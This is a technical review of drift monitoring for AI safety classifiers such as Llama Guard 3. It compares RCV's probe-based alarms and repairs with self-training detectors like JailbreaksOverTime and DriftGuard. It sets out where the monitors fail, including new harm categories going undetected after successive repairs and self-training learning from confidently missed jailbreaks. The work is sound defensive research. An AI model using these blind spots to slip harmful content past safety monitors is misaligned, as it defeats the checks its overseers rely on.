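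A probe might succeed by picking up on particular words, as *False Sense of Security* suggests probes for malicious prompts do. To check, Sandoval and Topcu ran the same procedure on counts of words and short character sequences instead of the hidden state. Judged by GPT-5-Nano's labels, the version using counts caught 7 to 56% of missed violations, compared with 29 to 81% for the hidden state, and trailed by at least 22 points in every case. The hidden state therefore contains something more useful than surface wording. But the check used familiar data, while *False Sense of Security* is mainly about unfamiliar data.

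### Detecting a new category of harm

For monitoring, RCV counts its correctness estimates below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for each verdict. An estimate below 0.5 means a reversal, and also counting those below 0.95 makes the monitor more sensitive. A CUSUM test on each of the four counts raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal rate.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with WildGuardMix. They trained the probes without ten categories of harm, such as fraud, disinformation and violence. Each test began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share of items from one of the missing categories rose steadily from zero to 30%. They ran ten tests for each category.

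The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of items. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since that share began to rise, roughly 420 of them from the new category. All of these alarms came from the "safe" verdicts, because the new categories mostly caused missed violations. In two further campaigns, made up of items that the classifier wrongly blocked, the alarms came from the "unsafe" verdicts in all 20 runs.

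On traffic with no new category, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs. All the runs came from a single stream, and part of that stream had also been used to choose the settings, so the true rate is less certain than the count suggests. At that rate, a service handling a million items a day would have about nine false alarms daily. Its operator could reduce them by raising the thresholds, but would then detect real changes later.

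| Monitor | New categories detected | Median share at first alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on the classifier's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC, adapted to raise alarms | not meaningful | not meaningful | 90 of 90 |

A plain KS test on the classifier's scores also detected every new category. It took about 1,200 more items than RCV but raised no false alarms, so RCV may have been faster only because its threshold was lower. ATC, which tracks the share of low-confidence items, raised an alarm on every clean run. That share was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the later traffic, a difference big enough to trigger an alarm over thousands of items.

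RCV's monitor might have a bigger advantage over a KS test when traffic changes harmlessly. A KS test responds to any change in the distribution of scores, whereas estimated errors don't necessarily rise just because a new topic is popular. But the clean runs contained no harmless changes, so they don't test this.

The estimates track real errors only while the probes are calibrated, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they assume calibration holds between refits. The map for each verdict still pools all categories of harm. Suppose a group of "safe" verdicts all get an estimate of 0.97, which is correct for familiar categories, but only 70% of those from a new category are right. If the new category grows to a third of the group, the group's accuracy falls to 88%, but the estimates don't change and none of them enters the monitor's counts. In the experiments, enough items from every new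 category did get low estimates, but the next category may not behave the same way.

The timing was also artificial, since one category arrived at a time and its share rose on a fixed schedule. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard model with a maintenance system that checks live traffic for new jailbreaks and categories of harm, and updates the model after confirming one. Its tests cover six threats that surfaced while the system was evolving. A comparable record of when each threat appeared and how quickly it spread would test RCV's monitor better than a steady rise.

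### Repairing the probes after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new items and refits the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged. The operator then tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. Compared with the levels before the drift, the share of violations caught must be no more than 5 points lower, and the share of acceptable items blocked no more than 5 points higher. If the probes fail, the operator adds 300 labels and tries again, up to four times in total. After that, the only option is to fine-tune the classifier.

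The probes passed within this budget in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the test set. That is far fewer than the thousands needed to fit the first probes, though the refit presumably also draws on those labels.

However, a refit could pass the test without improving the probes. Among the 79 successes, the refitted probes caught a larger share of violations than the old probes on the same test set in 44 episodes, the same share in 27 and a smaller share in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Most of the 35 refits without a gain were therefore probably unnecessary. The test was also noisy, with a standard error of 3 to 7 points on the share of violations caught, about as large as the tolerance.

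Without the limit on labels, 87 episodes passed. Extra labels explain only part of the difference. Of the 21 episodes that had failed, 11 now passed, but five of those passed within the original label budget, using a different sample. Three episodes that had originally passed now failed. The median change in violations caught between the first 300 labels and all available labels (up to 3,720) was zero. The 13 episodes that failed without the limit may therefore need a better representation of the text, or just a larger test set.

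Sandoval and Topcu followed only one episode through to fine-tuning, and it illustrates the second possibility. The probes had failed after 3,720 labels. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 480 items increased the share of violations it caught by about 6 percentage points, but usually made it block too many acceptable items until the probes were refitted. On a larger test of 2,820 items, both the fine-tuned classifier and the original passed with new probes, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

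Repairs can also make later problems harder to detect. In five further experiments, several new categories arrived one after another. After each successful repair, the monitor's normal rate included the latest category. The five sequences contained 12 successful repairs. Three sequences ended when the probes couldn't pass, and the other two ended when a new category raised no alarm. Those categories were fraud, which arrived fifth in its sequence, and material harm, which arrived fourth in its sequence. By then, the earlier categories made up 54% and 43%, respectively, of the traffic that the monitor treated as normal.

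Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose 5% of ordinary items get an estimate below 0.95, compared with 30% of items from a new category. If the new category grows to 30% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. If earlier attacks have already raised the rate among ordinary items to 20%, the same growth raises the overall rate only to 23%, which is much harder to distinguish from chance. Items are labelled only after an alarm, so Sandoval and Topcu cannot say how much harm the two undetected categories did.

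### Updating the classifier instead

Other systems respond to drift by retraining the classifier. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, adding new prompts to the training data with the labels the previous week's detector had given them. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining with human labels did no better. After the first month, the weekly update needed no human labels, whereas each of RCV's repairs needed hundreds.

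This worked because the drift was slow. A detector that still recognises most variants of a jailbreak can label them correctly and learn from the rest of their wording, but one that confidently passes a new attack will label it harmless and train on the mistake. The data may also have been unusually favourable to the method. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one website. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates repeatedly according to their popularity and combined them with different harmful requests.

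Self-training did worse than leaving the detector fixed in several variations. When the initial training data covered only a week, self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 98.0% for a fixed detector. In another variation, Piet and colleagues retrained only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which resembles RCV's repairs. Retraining on the classifier's own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 96.4% to 95.6%, but retraining on true labels raised it to 99.9%. The frozen model's representation therefore contained enough information for the classifier to keep up with the drift when trained on correct labels.

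On two types of machine-generated attack missing from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful responses, while a separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. The monitor takes a prompt that has produced a harmful response, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the rest of the prompt makes a language model comply with those too. Because it tests what a prompt does, it doesn't need a calibrated score, and the attack doesn't have to resemble earlier ones. However, it caught fewer jailbreaks than the detector on the main dataset, and it can detect an attack only after one has worked.

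Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested *DriftGuard*, which combines several monitors with retraining on selected mistakes, on a small toxicity classifier. When the comments shifted from earlier years to 2017, a measure of overall change in the text stayed well below its alarm threshold. But attacks on people's identity rose by 3 percentage points and missed toxic comments rose by 1 point, and the monitors for those two quantities raised alarms. A general drift test can therefore miss a change that matters, although the comparison is uneven because the successful monitors used human annotations or true labels and the general test used neither.

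After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the classifier on 800 examples, mainly toxic comments that it scored low and harmless ones that it scored high. On the 2017 comments, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. Updating on 800 random examples, half of them toxic, raised it only to 85.0%. But Xin and colleagues report that missed toxic comments made up 6.1% of all comments after the selective update and only 5.0% after the random one. Dividing each figure by the share of toxic comments missed implies that half the test comments were toxic for the selective update and a third for the random one. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same test data, so they do not establish which update was better.

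A harder test moved the classifier from ordinary toxic comments to hate speech written to fool classifiers. The selective update raised the share of hate speech caught from 71% to 85%, but accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. The published figures imply that the updated classifier flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63%. RCV's post-repair test would have rejected the update because that increase exceeds 5 points.
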